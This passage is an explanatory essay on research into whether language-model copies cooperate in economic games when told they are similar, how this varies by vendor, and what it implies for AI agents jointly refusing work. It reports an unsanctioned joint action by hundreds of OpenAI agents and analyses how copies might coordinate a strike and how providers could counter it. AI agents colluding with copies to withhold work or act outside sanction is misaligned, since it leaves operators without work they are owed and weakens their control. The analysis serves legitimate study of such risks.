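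Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximize their own points, then told each one how similar its decision-making was to its partner's, from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba went from always defecting to always cooperating by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, because it treated its partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity and never at higher levels. The researchers took only ten samples per decision, but these differences are too large to be noise.

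The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. They usually looked for the choice that would earn them the most points and rarely mentioned the welfare of the pair. Copies could refuse together for the same reason, without any loyalty to each other. Self-interest also favors cooperation more as the gain from it grows. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation worth 3 or 7 extra points, the theoretical threshold for cooperating fell from 50 percent similarity to about 20 or 10 percent, and several models began cooperating at correspondingly lower levels.

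Whether models share weights may matter less than whether they expect to reason alike. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that models cooperated when they expected each other to reach the same conclusion, whether or not they were the same model. Models from different makers could therefore cooperate. Kundu and colleagues had five models play one another with similarity scores based on their answers to moral questions or personality tests, and the players gained about 72 percent of what full cooperation would have added. When the scores were based on a very hard knowledge exam, on which the models' answers differed widely, the models defected nearly every time.

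Cooperation on this basis would be fragile. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that read one another's reasoning also judged themselves more similar than their answers showed. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same comparison in terms of differences. Somebody who wanted agents to act together could tell them they were alike, and a provider could discourage joint action by telling them they were different.

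Cooperation also gets harder with more players. In a three-player game, in which each player could contribute to a common pot that was then multiplied and shared equally, similarity did much less to produce cooperation. The theory's guarantee also weakens as players are added, because it depends on the chance that every other player follows. If each partner independently has a 99 percent chance of following, ten partners all follow about 90 percent of the time, but 999 almost never do. This test is too strict for a strike, which doesn't need every copy to take part, but the trend fits Drexler's argument that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows.

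Earlier experiments found that better reasoning made cooperation less likely. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models often became free-riders, keeping their own money while benefiting from what others put into a common pot. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. These results are compatible with those of Kundu and colleagues, because a model that reasons carefully will defect against independent partners but may cooperate if it believes its partners reason as it does. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favor reasoning that treats one's own choice as evidence about others' choices. More capable copies might therefore cooperate more if they knew they were dealing with copies.

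### Differences between makers

Models from different makers differ much more in how cooperative they are than in how well they compete. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in economic games and found that the most cooperative models cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Anthropic's four leading models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 percent. The maker explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason.

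This is the best evidence here that a mix of vendors would make joint refusal harder. If one family cooperated 70 percent of the time and another 4 percent, and they decided independently, both would cooperate about 3 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for two models from the first family. But the rates probably depend heavily on the instructions, since Claude Haiku 4.5 defected essentially every time when Kundu and colleagues told it to maximize its own points and said nothing about similarity.

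Models in the same family can also differ a lot from each other. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared the patterns of activity inside 23 open-weight models as they processed the same texts. Pairs from the same family tended to be more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers then had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, play four games that required cooperation. Pairs with more similar internal patterns did better, even after allowing for differences in size and ability. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar.

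A good score in these games partly reflects how well one model can predict another, so Potter and colleagues did not show that similar models are more willing to make sacrifices for each other. But to act together without contact, models mainly need to predict each other. If training methods converge and models from different makers become more alike internally, buying from several vendors could protect customers less than it does now.

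### From games to joint withholding

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an unsanctioned joint action in July. This is stronger evidence than any of the games that agents can act together outside a laboratory exercise. But these agents took part by doing something, whereas a strike would require them to stop working and hold out for a demand.

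None of the experiments above tested whether agents would refuse work together. In the games, the researchers allowed cooperation and a model that chose it risked only a point or two, while an agent that refuses to work disobeys its instructions and may face retraining. The researchers also explained the situation to the models, including the reward and the fact that they had a partner. Agents at work would have to find out for themselves that other copies were considering a refusal, what those copies wanted and when to go back to work.

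If only some copies refused a task, the provider could shut those down and start others. If 60 percent refused, each deciding separately, the provider would have to start an average of 2.5 copies to get one that works, which would delay the dental firm's invoices by minutes. If the copies refused because of a message they had all read, the provider could keep that message from the new ones. Restarting copies would fail only if nearly every copy refused in nearly every context. Copies that had identical instructions and were trying to agree matched 72 percent of the time, which is well short of that.

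A direct test would give agents real tasks and a reason to refuse some of them. Researchers could then compare refusal rates when agents believe they are alone and when they believe that copies of themselves, or models from another maker, face the same choice. Testing one copy on its own would miss a tendency to refuse that appears only when an agent believes its copies are refusing too.
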